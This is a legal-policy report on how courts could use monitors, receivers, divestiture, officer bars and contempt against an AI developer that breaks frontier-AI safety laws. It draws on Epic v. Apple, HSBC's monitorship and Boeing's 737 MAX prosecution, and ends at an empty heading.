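# What structural court remedies could achieve against a noncompliant AI developer

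## What a court can order a company to do

A structural remedy is a court order that changes who owns, runs or oversees a company. In 1911, the US Supreme Court upheld a decree that broke Standard Oil into 34 companies, according to the US antitrust agencies' contribution to the OECD's *Remedies and Commitments in Abuse Cases* (2022). American judges have since put an outsider in charge of a state's prison medical system and banned executives from whole industries.

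These powers now matter for artificial intelligence because lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have put safety obligations on frontier AI developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose models. The obligations include following a published safety plan and reporting serious incidents. If a developer ignored these obligations and then a court order to comply, a structural remedy would be about the strongest measure a civil court could take.

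### Penalties, conduct remedies and structural remedies

Suppose a developer learns that one of its models has caused a serious incident, and hides it. A penalty makes the company pay for that breach, but lets it carry on as before. A conduct remedy orders the company to do something, such as report every future incident within three days, but relies on the people who hid the last one to comply. A structural remedy replaces those people, appoints someone to check on them, or removes part of the business from their control.

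The mildest structural remedy is a monitor, an outsider (usually paid by the company) who checks compliance and reports to a prosecutor, agency or court. Management keeps all its powers. A monitor can ask for documents, interview staff and make recommendations, but if executives ignore the recommendations, the monitor can only report this and wait for someone with authority to act.

Divestiture is the forced sale or spin-off of a business, subsidiary or asset. New owners permanently take control of the divested part, while the old managers keep running the rest. The remedy is attractive largely because the court has little left to supervise once the sale closes.

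A receiver takes control of the property or organisation from the directors and officers. The receiver answers to the judge and can hire and dismiss staff, sign contracts and sell assets. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has a close equivalent called a custodian.

A court can also remove an individual, usually through an officer and director bar, which forbids them from serving as an executive or board member for a period or for life. The company is otherwise unchanged, and whoever normally picks its leaders picks the replacement. If the person removed is a founder who controls the votes, they may be able to choose their own successor.

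### Where the power comes from

A judge can order a remedy only if a statute, the court's general equitable power, or the company's own agreement authorizes it.

Some statutes specify the remedy a court can order. Federal securities law allows a court to bar a person who has committed securities fraud from running a public company, and Delaware's corporation statute provides for a custodian when a board is too deadlocked to act. But the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, gives courts jurisdiction to prevent violations and leaves the form of the order to the judge. A statute's wording can decide a case. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a provision allowing the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to seek injunctions did not also allow it to recover a wrongdoer's profits.

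A court's equitable power is older and vaguer than its statutory power. Equity is a body of judge-made law inherited from the English Court of Chancery. It lets a court order someone to act, not only award money, and it is the source of injunctions and most receiverships. Courts often rely on a statute and equity together. For example, a federal court banned Martin Shkreli from the pharmaceutical industry for life after the drug company he founded raised the price of an essential medicine by more than 4,000%. According to the OECD paper, the judge cited the FTC Act, a New York statute against business illegality and the court's own equitable powers.

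Shkreli's co-defendant, Kevin Mulleady, settled just before trial and agreed to an order that also bars him from the industry, with narrow exceptions. A settlement like this, which the court enters as its own order, is called a consent decree, and the judge can enforce it like any other order.

Most monitors are appointed with the company's consent. Prosecutors usually settle with a large company before any court has found a violation, often through a deferred prosecution agreement, in which they file charges but suspend them while the company meets conditions. Because there is no judgment on which a judge could base an order, a monitor can be appointed only if the company agrees. The company has reason to agree because it may lose licences or government contracts if convicted, while a monitor brings mainly fees and inconvenience.

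A consent decree can also go further than anything the court could have ordered after a trial, as the Supreme Court held in 1986 in a case about Cleveland's firefighters. A judge's power to appoint a monitor without consent is less certain. In *Cobell v. Norton* (2003), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that a trial judge could not give a monitor broad power to investigate the Interior Department against the department's wishes. Judges can still impose monitors on unwilling companies, as one did to Apple in 2013 after finding that it had conspired to raise e-book prices. A company that instead negotiates over a monitor can bargain over the monitor's scope and term, and often has a say in who is appointed.

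### From complaint to appeal, and the rule of fit

A case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff describes the violation and asks for a particular remedy. The two sides exchange documents and question witnesses, and the court then decides liability, usually after a trial if the parties have not settled. The court turns to the remedy only after it has found the defendant liable. In a complex case, the judge holds a separate hearing on what order would cure the violation. An appeals court threw out the breakup of Microsoft in 2001 partly because the trial judge had skipped that hearing. The judge may write the order or have someone else draw up a plan. In the Corn Products case of 1916, the court required a divestiture plan within 120 days of the judgment. The losing side can then appeal and ask for a stay, which suspends the order during the appeal.

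A judge can appoint a receiver at the start of a case if the judge has good reason to think that managers will hide or waste assets.

Any order must fit the violation that the plaintiff proved, and civil relief may not punish. Writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, Judge Milan Smith (2025) restated the rule in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc.* that an injunction must be "tailored to remedy the specific harm alleged."

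Judges have a good deal of freedom in choosing antitrust remedies. The agencies' paper for the OECD quotes decisions allowing a court to go beyond the exact act it found illegal and block other ways of achieving the same result. It also quotes a 1961 ruling that, once the government has proved a violation, courts should resolve doubts about the remedy in the government's favour. Standard Oil had built its monopoly by buying competitors, so breaking it up undid the violation. In Corn Products and Grinnell (1966), courts ordered divestiture partly because they expected an injunction to be hard to police over many years.

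That last reason is relevant to AI, where an outsider may struggle to tell whether a developer is complying, but it would not be enough to justify a breakup. A developer that withholds an incident report has not acquired anything that a forced sale would give back, and an order to report, with a monitor to check the reports, fits the breach far better. A court has more options when the defendant has a bad record. The judge who banned Shkreli for life pointed to "egregious, deliberate, repetitive, long-running, and ultimately dangerous illegal conduct" and concluded that a narrower injunction would not protect the public.

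### Contempt: Epic v. Apple

A company that disobeys an order risks contempt. In the Ninth Circuit, a party is in civil contempt if it fails to take all reasonable steps within its power to comply with a "specific and definite" order. The other side must prove this by clear and convincing evidence. A party that sincerely but unreasonably believed it was complying can still be held in contempt.

Civil contempt sanctions are meant to make a company obey a court order or to compensate those harmed by its disobedience. Criminal contempt sanctions are meant to punish, so the company gets the protections of a criminal case, including the requirement of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Courts distinguish the two mainly by whether the company can end the sanction by complying.

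Apple's dispute with Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, shows how this works against a technology company with good lawyers and a lot of revenue at stake. Epic sued in 2020 over the App Store, where Apple took a 30% commission on digital purchases and barred app developers from directing customers to cheaper ways of paying. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected the antitrust claims but found that the ban broke California's unfair competition law. In September 2021 she ordered Apple to stop prohibiting buttons, links and "other calls to action" that led to outside payment. Appeals kept the order from taking effect until January 2024.

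Apple then permitted the links but charged 27% on purchases made through them. This was a discount of three percentage points, which was less than developers would pay to process payments themselves, so Apple knew that leaving its system would cost them more than staying. Apple also limited the links to plain text in five set templates, kept them off the pages where users bought things, and showed a full-screen warning to anyone who tapped one. Staff had discussed how to make the warning "scarier", and Apple had modelled how many customers would have to abandon their purchases partway before the links stopped being worthwhile for developers.

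Epic went back to court two months later. Gonzalez Rogers heard evidence in May 2024 and suspected that Apple was withholding its real reasons. She ordered it to produce its internal documents and resumed the hearing in February 2025. On 30 April 2025 she held Apple in civil contempt, finding that it had wilfully violated the injunction. She barred Apple from charging any commission on outside purchases, lifted most of the restrictions on links, and referred Apple and one of its officers for criminal investigation.

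The Ninth Circuit's decision of 11 December 2025 went mostly against Apple. Judge Smith upheld the contempt finding, reasoning that a commission high enough to stop outside purchases in effect prohibits them, and that a company cannot escape an injunction through a "dubiously literal" reading. He also kept most of the rules on links. But he reversed the total ban on commissions because the injunction had barred only prohibitive fees. The ban was also permanent, so Apple could not end it by complying, which made it look like a punishment imposed without the safeguards of a criminal case.

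The opinion also describes a sanction that would have survived, in which Apple could charge no commission until it proposed a reasonable one, supported by analysis from an independent court-appointed expert, and the judge approved it. A court could similarly bar an AI developer in contempt of a safety order from a particular deployment until an independent expert confirmed that the developer had done the required tests. The sanction would be civil because the developer could end it by complying.

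The case is still pending before the Supreme Court, which agreed on 30 June 2026 to review a single question. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026) frames it as whether a court may find contempt for violating an injunction's "spirit" when the text is silent on the conduct, or only for breaching an order that clearly forbids it. The US Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Court, took neither side but rejected the "spirit" standard, according to AppleInsider's *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's Epic arguments* (2026).

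Gonzalez Rogers meanwhile continued the process of setting a fee. In August she refused to pause that process, citing Apple's "propensity for delay", according to MLex's *Apple loses bid to stay app store litigation during Supreme Court review* (2026). She gave Apple 24 hours to submit its proposed fee. MacRumors' *Supreme Court Lets Apple Delay App Store Fee Fight for 24 Hours* (2026) reported that Justice Elena Kagan granted a one-day reprieve. Kagan denied a longer stay the next day. The Supreme Court's docket for *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026) lists argument for 11 January 2027.

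Apple could win there and still be in contempt over two of its link restrictions, which the Ninth Circuit found broke the letter of the injunction. The finding on the 27% commission is easier to challenge because the injunction does not mention commissions. If Apple wins, judges would have to spell out forbidden conduct in advance, in other industries as well as app stores. That is already hard for payment buttons, and it would be harder for safety testing because the methods may change before the appeals are over.

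Enforcement was also slow. The judge found Apple in contempt more than fifteen months after the injunction took effect, and found no evidence that any developer had chosen to use outside links on Apple's terms.

### The safety obligations on frontier developers in December 2026

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it mainly requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents and respect whistleblower protections.

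New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar but not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Developers must report critical safety incidents to a new state office within 72 hours.

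The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Providers of the most capable ones must evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission has been able to fine those providers since 2 August 2026.

The three laws differ most in what happens after a breach. The California penalties below come from Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), and the note on whistleblowers comes from Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025).

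| Law | Who can enforce it | Maximum penalty | Remedy beyond money |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | State attorney general only; whistleblowers for their own protections | $1 million per violation | None for the safety duties; whistleblowers can win injunctions and legal fees |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | State attorney general; a new state office for missing or false disclosure statements | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing or uncorrected disclosure statement | None in the text |
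| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission can call for risk-reducing measures, or for the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

The maximum American penalties are small. For a company at the threshold of $500 million in revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and the share shrinks as the company grows. The RAISE Act bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, but the only stated consequence for doing so, apart from the unpaid fees, is the penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

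The European rules go further, but a regulator enforces them. The Commission can demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it and fine a provider that refuses to take a measure the Commission has requested. The EU's courts review the Commission's decisions afterwards. The rules don't provide for a receiver, a forced sale or the removal of an executive.

Both American laws make it a violation for a developer not to follow its own framework, so the developer writes its most substantial duty itself. It can also change that duty. For a material change, New York requires only that the company publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. A judge who wanted to hold a company to its framework would therefore have to fix the terms in the order. In federal court, the order would have to spell them out, because the federal rules require an injunction to describe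 the required acts without referring to another document. Suits under the two state laws would normally start in state courts, which have their own rules but also require a clear order before finding contempt.

The federal government could weaken the state laws before a court orders any of these remedies. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

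If the state laws survive, an attorney general who wanted more than money would have to use other statutes. In California, the most likely option is the unfair competition statute behind the Apple injunction. New York's RAISE Act expressly preserves remedies under existing law. One of these is Section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which lets the attorney general seek an injunction against a business that repeatedly breaks the law. The court cited that section when it banned Shkreli from his industry. A developer would answer that the legislature chose modest fines on purpose, and there is some evidence for this. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* notes that the amendment cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

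## HSBC and the measured effect of corporate monitors

Prosecutors have used monitors, the mildest structural remedy, often enough for researchers to compare companies with and without them. The case of HSBC, a global bank based in London, shows what a monitor does at a very large company that had ignored warnings from its own staff.

### HSBC's failures and the 2012 agreement

Between 2006 and 2010, HSBC's American bank had far too few staff checking for money laundering. It kept Mexico in its lowest risk category until at least 2009 and failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC Mexico. Drug traffickers, including the Sinaloa cartel, laundered at least $881 million through the American bank, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering*.

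HSBC also helped customers evade American sanctions. From the mid-1990s to 2006 it allowed about $660 million in prohibited payments, often after removing the details that would have set off other banks' filters. HSBC's American bank complained repeatedly to senior compliance officers in London from 2001. In 2003 the group's head of compliance acknowledged that altering payment messages could lead to a sanctions case, but HSBC gave its affiliates exemptions that let them continue for three more years.

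In December 2012 HSBC admitted all this and agreed to forfeit $1.256 billion and pay $665 million in civil penalties, about $1.9 billion in total. Prosecutors filed four felony charges and suspended them for five years under a deferred prosecution agreement. The agreement let HSBC avoid a criminal record, which might have made it lose some of its most lucrative American business, according to BloombergQuint's *HSBC Escapes Prosecution as U.S. Ends 5-Year Deferred Deal* (2017).

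By then, the bank already had a new chief executive and chairman, and 18 of its 21 most senior officers had taken up their posts since the start of 2011, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*. HSBC's American bank had increased its anti-money-laundering staff from 92 full-time employees in January 2010 to about 880 in May 2012. These changes make it hard to know how much credit the monitor deserves for what came later.

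### How a monitorship works

Prosecutors choose the monitor, but usually from the company's own list. HSBC had to propose three candidates who knew American and British money-laundering law and were independent of the bank. The Justice Department could reject them and ask for more. The job went to Michael Cherkasky, the chief executive of Exiger (Corporate Crime Reporter's *Second Circuit Court of Appeals Blocks Release of HSBC Monitor Report*). He started in 2013.

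The procedure is similar today. Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Department's Criminal Division, set it out in his May 2025 *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*. The company nominates three to five people and says which one it prefers. Prosecutors interview the candidates and recommend one to a committee. The company must also promise not to hire the monitor for at least two years after the work ends, so that the monitor has less reason to be lenient in the hope of a later job.

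The company pays for the monitor's whole team, which may include lawyers, forensic accountants and compliance consultants. The monitor writes a work plan, then tests whether the company's controls work. After each review, the monitor sends the company and the prosecutors a report with recommendations, and checks in later reviews whether the company has carried them out.

A monitor's powers depend on the agreement. Cherkasky had to evaluate HSBC's controls across the whole group and its progress on dozens of promised reforms. He could change or drop a reform if he found it impractical and the Department approved. The monitor at Bristol-Myers Squibb, a drug company that settled securities fraud charges in 2005, had more power. He could require the company to take any step he thought necessary to comply with the agreement, and executives could see his quarterly reports only after prosecutors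 had reviewed them.

HSBC's agreement left enforcement to the Justice Department, which could extend the term by up to a year or revive the charges if it decided that the bank had knowingly broken the agreement. HSBC had promised not to dispute the facts it had admitted, so it would have had little defence at a trial. Under the Criminal Division's current agreements, company leaders must certify at the end of the term, under penalty of law, that they have put an effective compliance programme in place.

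### What HSBC's monitor reported

Most of what the public knows about Cherkasky's findings comes from a letter that prosecutors sent to the court in April 2015, more than two years into the agreement. He believed that HSBC was acting in good faith and making real progress, but that some of it was too slow and the bank had "a substantial amount of work left to do" to put its written policies into practice. Senior managers in one business line had not cooperated properly with internal compliance reviews. In *HSBC Has a Long Way to Go*, the advocacy group Public Citizen questioned whether the promised reform was happening at all.

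The full report was about 1,000 pages long, according to the University of Virginia School of Law's *Second Circuit Ruling on HSBC Deferred-Prosecution Agreement Suggests Judges Are Potted Plants*. The public never got to read it, although John Gleeson, the federal judge in Brooklyn who had the case, tried to release it. Gleeson believed that the parties had put their agreement under his supervision by filing it in his court. He approved the agreement in July 2013 on the condition that they send him quarterly updates. After the April 2015 letter, he ordered the government to file the monitor's report as well.

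In November 2015 Hubert Dean Moore, an HSBC mortgage customer, asked to see the monitor's report. The Justice Department objected that publication would make the monitor less effective and show criminals where the bank's controls were weak. Judge Gleeson ordered the release of a redacted version in January 2016, and both the Department and HSBC appealed.

In July 2017, the Second Circuit sided with HSBC and the Justice Department, which had appealed District Judge John Gleeson's order to release the monitor's report. Chief Judge Robert Katzmann wrote in *United States of America v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A.* (2017) that a judge has no authority to supervise a deferred prosecution agreement unless there are signs of impropriety, and that the bank's slow progress was not such a sign. Because Gleeson had no authority to supervise the agreement, the report was not a court document that the public had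 a right to see.

Katzmann contrasted this with two earlier cases in which judges had a supervisory role. In one, an officer investigated union corruption under a consent decree, and in the other, consultants checked conditions in a county's jails under a settlement the court could enforce. The public had a right of access to the reports in both. A monitor who checked an AI developer under a consent decree would probably be treated like those in the two earlier cases, so a judge could read the reports and the public might see parts of them. The developer would presumably ask for redactions on the same grounds as HSBC's, because a report on weak security or dangerous model abilities could help attackers.

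HSBC's deferred prosecution agreement expired on schedule in December 2017, and the U.S. Department of Justice moved to drop the charges. The next month HSBC signed another, over currency traders who had misused two clients' confidential information in 2010 and 2011 and earned the bank $46.4 million. The Department decided this one did not need an independent monitor, because of the bank's reforms and its promise to report on its own compliance.

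### Do monitored companies break the law less?

HSBC's progress could have come from the monitor, the new executives or the fear of prosecution, and a single case cannot separate their effects. *Out of Site, Out of Mind?* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) tried to do so by studying 193 agreements that listed companies made with the Justice Department between 2001 and 2019. Some were deferred prosecution agreements and the rest were non-prosecution agreements, which set similar conditions but in which prosecutors file no charges. Fifty-nine of the 193 required a monitor.

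The researchers counted violations using Violation Tracker, a database of penalties from 47 federal agencies. They then compared how the count changed at monitored and unmonitored companies over the same three stages: after the original misconduct, during the agreement, and after it ended. Both groups faced prosecution if they broke their agreements, so the comparison separates the monitor's effect from the effect of that threat.

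Prosecutors don't assign monitors at random, so the researchers also tried to make the two groups more alike. They did this in three ways:

- They grouped companies by size, penalty, share of independent directors, whether they had reported themselves, and whether their agreement required board changes.
- They gave more weight to unmonitored companies that resembled the monitored ones.
- They matched agreements whose compliance requirements had similar wording.

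The table below converts the basic estimate from each comparison into a percentage change in violations at monitored companies relative to unmonitored ones.

| Comparison | After the misconduct, before the agreement | While the monitor was there | After the monitor left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | −6% | −23% | −9% |
| Grouped by characteristics | −17% | −25% | −13% |
| Weighted to resemble each other | +1% | −27% | −2% |
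| Matched by wording of agreement | −2% to −4% | −18% to −19% | −1% to −2% |

Across several versions of the first comparison, Gallo and colleagues found 18–25% fewer violations while the monitor was in place. None of the differences after the monitor left was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that companies went back to their old level of violations.

They equated the fall with 8 to 12 fewer violations per company, but this figure is too high for a typical monitorship. They applied the percentage to a company's average of 46 violations over a study period of up to 20 years, while the average monitor stayed for 31 months. Over 31 months, the same percentage comes to one or two fewer violations.

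### How far to trust the result

The biggest concern is that monitored companies already differed from unmonitored ones. They paid larger penalties and had fewer independent directors, and prosecutors required board changes at 78% of them, compared with 40% of the others. Companies in worse shape may have had more room to improve.

There is some good evidence that the monitors themselves reduced violations. If the monitored companies had been improving for other reasons, violations should have stayed low after the monitors left, but they seem to have risen. Similar companies also got different treatment depending on who was in office, because some administrations favored monitors more than others. Gallo and colleagues calculated that unmeasured differences between companies would have to matter at least twice as much as the measured ones to explain the whole effect.

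But in the comparison in the table's second row, violations at monitored companies had already fallen by 17% before the agreement, an estimate on the edge of statistical significance. Some of the later fall may therefore have begun before the monitor arrived. The other comparisons show little or no early fall.

Another problem is that the database contains only violations that an agency caught and penalised. If agencies relaxed because a monitor was already watching, recorded violations would fall even if the company behaved no better. The researchers tested this with Environmental Protection Agency inspections and found no statistically significant drop in them. However, among companies that the agency inspected at all, they estimated roughly 23% fewer inspections while the monitor was there, about as large as the fall in violations. That estimate is imprecise, and inspections may not have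 fallen, but the test does not rule the problem out. Monitors can also uncover offences that would otherwise have stayed hidden, which would make them look less effective than they are.

A penalty can also come years after the offence. HSBC's 2018 agreement came a month after its monitorship ended, but it concerned trades made before the monitor was appointed. Cases like this could make companies' conduct after a monitor leaves look worse than it is.

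Most of the violations also differed in kind from those the monitors were appointed to prevent. Nearly half of the monitors were appointed in foreign bribery cases, while 37% of the violations concerned employment law and 25% the environment. The result held when the researchers left out violations of the same type as the original offence, so it seems to reflect a company's general behaviour. It is weaker evidence about whether a monitor can prevent a single rare and very serious event, which is the purpose of many AI safety obligations.

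The fall in violations during the monitor's term appears in every comparison. The evidence that the benefit disappears afterwards is weaker, because the estimates for that period range from 1% to 13% fewer violations and are too imprecise to rule out a modest lasting benefit.

Gallo and colleagues' evidence on company culture is open to a similar objection. They measured how often executives used words related to ethics and compliance when answering questions on earnings calls. At monitored companies, the measure rose by about a quarter during the monitor's term. The researchers concluded that this improvement did not last, but their estimates for the years after the monitor left are slightly higher than those for the monitor's term. The later estimates fall short of statistical significance only because they are less precise.

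### Why monitorships might fall short

The legal scholars Cristie Ford and David Hess interviewed people involved in monitorships for *Can Corporate Monitorships Improve Corporate Compliance?* (2009). They argued that monitors tended to focus on whether a company had the right policies and procedures, and often did not address the culture that had led to the violation. One reason was that monitors were usually lawyers and former prosecutors, who are trained to look for breaches of rules. Interviews can't show how common this is, but the backgrounds of the monitors in the later study fit the argument. Of the 57 the researchers could identify, 86% had a law degree and 72% were former prosecutors. Only a quarter had been a monitor before.

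A monitor's experience and time in the role may matter. Improvements in the earnings-call measure lasted longer at companies whose monitor had done the job before or stayed longer. Gallo and colleagues found no such link with violations, but with so few monitored companies they could easily have missed one. For an AI developer, this suggests appointing a monitor who understands how the company trains and tests its models, or giving a lawyer a technical team, and allowing enough time for new habits to form.

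### The Justice Department's 2025 policy

Support for monitors has depended heavily on who runs the Justice Department. Under President Obama, about a third of agreements required one. The first Trump administration told prosecutors in 2018 to use monitors more selectively, and the Biden administration dropped that approach in 2021. Decisions could also vary within a single administration. In January 2021, for example, prosecutors did not require an independent monitor at Boeing.

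Galeotti's memo of 12 May 2025 again made it harder to impose monitors. Prosecutors must now consider how likely the crime is to recur and harm important American interests, whether a regulator can supervise the company instead, how good the company's compliance programme is, and whether the company can test that programme itself. The head of the Criminal Division must approve each monitor.

The US Department of Justice now gives companies with a monitor more protection against high costs. According to Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025), cost limits and required regular meetings are among the most notable changes. The agreement must cap the monitor's hourly rates, and the Department must approve a cost estimate before each phase of the work. The monitor, the company and prosecutors must hold a joint meeting at least twice a year.

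The Department also began reviewing whether each existing monitorship was still necessary, Mondaq reported. In 2025 the Department ended monitoring early for Glencore, a mining and trading company that had pleaded guilty to bribery and market manipulation.

Cost is the best argument for the policy. Gallo and colleagues estimated that a monitorship costs $30–50 million on average, or about 2% of a company's annual net income, and one reportedly cost $130 million. They also found that monitored companies applied for fewer patents after the monitor left, and that the estimated value of their patents fell by 56% relative to those of unmonitored companies. The patent estimates barely meet the loosest conventional threshold for statistical significance, but an AI developer would cite them because its business depends on research.

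Companies also complain of scope creep, in which a monitor keeps widening the investigation. Monitors who bill by the hour have a financial reason to do this. At Bristol-Myers Squibb, a monitor appointed after a securities fraud case uncovered unrelated antitrust violations, and the chief executive lost his job. The company later pleaded guilty to making false statements to the government. A strict limit on the monitor's scope might have left those offences undiscovered.

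The main risk of the 2025 policy is that a monitor who finds something unexpected may have to ask the Department for more money before following it up, while the company can argue at regular meetings that the extra work is unnecessary. The policy also gives weight to the company's own tests and its leaders' promises. But at HSBC, internal warnings had failed for years, and some senior managers were still resisting internal reviews after the whole leadership had changed.

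HSBC might well get a monitor even under the new policy, since Galeotti listed sanctions evasion and crimes that help drug cartels among the offences that could justify one. An AI developer that hid a safety incident would be a less obvious candidate. Breaking the California or New York safety law is not in itself a federal crime, so federal prosecutors would need another charge, such as fraud or lying to investigators.

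The memo does not bind state attorneys general or judges, who could still seek or order a monitor for an AI developer within the limits of their powers. If the benefit does fade when the monitor leaves, they would have good reason to set a term longer than the usual two or three years. The company's good behavior under supervision would also be a weak reason to end the term early.

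## Boeing: safety promises without an independent monitor

In 2021, prosecutors settled with Boeing without requiring a monitor. Three years later, they concluded that the company had broken the agreement. The case is closer to AI safety than HSBC's because it began with an engineering failure that killed hundreds of people, although prosecutors charged the company only with fraud.

### Two crashes and a fraud charge

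Two crashes of Boeing 737 MAX planes killed 346 people. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after takeoff in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. The Associated Press (2026) reported that in both crashes, flight-control software reacted to a single faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down, and the pilots could not regain control.

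The software, MCAS, compensated for the MAX's larger engines, which made the nose pitch up in certain sharp, high-speed turns. Boeing originally designed it to work only in those turns, at roughly 60–80% of the speed of sound. Boeing later extended the range down to 20%, so MCAS could also activate at the low speeds typical of takeoff and landing.

Boeing disclosed this change to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) staff who checked whether the design was airworthy, but not to the Aircraft Evaluation Group, a separate part of the FAA that decided how much training pilots needed. Boeing wanted the group to require only a few hours of training on a computer or tablet, because simulator training would have made the MAX more expensive for airlines to adopt.

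In November 2016 the MAX's chief technical pilot noticed MCAS working at low speed in a simulator. He told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", but neither man corrected the old description of MCAS that the group had. Boeing admitted these facts, which appear in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025).

Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the Aircraft Evaluation Group. To win, they would have had to prove that employees deliberately misled the group, but not that letting one sensor trigger MCAS was bad engineering. If Boeing had built the same software and described it honestly, this charge would not have applied.

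### Three years of self-reporting

On 7 January 2021 prosecutors filed the charge and suspended it for three years under a deferred prosecution agreement. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, as Levin (2021) reported in *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle 737 Max fraud charge*. Of this, $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines and $500 million was compensation for the victims' families. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, the amount Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training.

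Boeing also promised to run a compliance programme to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations. It met prosecutors at least once a quarter and sent them yearly reports on its own progress. Prosecutors had decided against a monitor partly because they believed that the deception was not widespread and that senior managers had not helped with it.

The families asked Reed O'Connor, the federal judge hearing the case in Fort Worth, Texas, to add a monitor. He refused in February 2023, as Compliance Week reported. He found that the Department had violated the families' rights by negotiating the agreement without consulting them, but that he had no authority to change its terms. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, agreed that December that he could not rewrite it. The Second Circuit had taken much the same view of the judge's role in HSBC's case.

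On 5 January 2024, two days before the three-year term ended, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in mid-air. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel for a repair, left no record of doing so, and closed it without the four bolts that held it in place.

In May 2024 the Justice Department declared that Boeing had breached the agreement. Prosecutors described three problems in the factories:

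- **Out-of-sequence work.** Doing assembly steps in the wrong order makes defects more likely. Boeing's own assessments warned between 2021 and 2023 that this could lead it to deliver an unairworthy plane, but senior executives put keeping planes moving through the factories first.
- **Missing records.** Employees repeatedly failed to record that they had removed a part, so Boeing could not verify that anyone had reinstalled it correctly.
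- **False stamps.** Mechanics and inspectors "stamp" each step to confirm that it is complete. Boeing received hundreds of internal reports that staff were not following the stamping rules. At its 787 factory in South Carolina, some had stamped steps that were unfinished.

These are manufacturing failures, but the agreement was about fraud. Prosecutors connected the two through the certification Boeing must give the FAA before delivering a plane to an American customer, which states that the plane matches the approved design and is safe to fly. If the factory's records are wrong, that certification may be false, so a company that tolerates bad records has not done enough to prevent fraud. The argument is reasonable, but it enforces careful manufacturing only indirectly.

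The findings also show why self-reporting is a weak substitute for a monitor. Boeing's compliance department was responsible for preventing fraud but took no part in the assessments of out-of-sequence work. It therefore never considered whether that work could lead to false statements to the FAA, and Boeing could not report a risk it had not recognised. Boeing did tell prosecutors about the false stamps in South Carolina, but only in April 2024, after the term had ended. A monitor might have found these problems earlier, although one who looked only at policies and training could have missed them too.

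Boeing maintained that it had honoured the agreement. But it had agreed in 2021 that prosecutors alone would decide whether it was in breach.

### The rejected plea deal

The breach allowed prosecutors to revive the charge, and in July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty. The terms in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024) included three years of probation, another $243.6 million in fines and at least $455 million in spending on compliance, quality and safety. Boeing would also have had to hire an independent monitor. Experts told Fortune (2024) that the deal's effect on safety could depend on how much power the monitor had.

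Under the rejected plea deal, prosecutors would have advertised the monitor's job, chosen someone with feedback from Boeing and given the judge ten days to raise concerns. Boeing could have vetoed one of six candidates, according to ABC News' *US judge rejects Boeing's plea deal in a conspiracy case*. The monitor would have sent prosecutors a confidential report each year and filed a public summary.

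Boeing's probation required it to hire the monitor but not to follow the monitor's recommendations, so only prosecutors could have responded if Boeing had ignored them.

O'Connor rejected the deal on 5 December 2024. He wrote that giving the court such a small role in choosing and overseeing the monitor "undermines public confidence in Boeing's probation", according to OPB's *Court rejects Boeing plea deal stemming from 737 Max crashes* (2024). He also objected that the Department's diversity policy might influence the choice of monitor. Todd Haugh, a business law expert at Indiana University, told the Associated Press that a judge could legitimately reject a plea deal because it took away the court's sentencing power, but he could not recall another judge rejecting one over diversity.

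The families had opposed the deal as too lenient. FreightWaves' *Boeing's $243M plea deal rejected by federal judge* reported that they wanted the court to choose the monitor and receive the monitor's reports. O'Connor could not add the stronger monitor they wanted because he could only accept or reject the deal as written. His rejection of the deal sent the case back to prosecutors, who were working under a new administration within weeks.

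### The 2025 agreement

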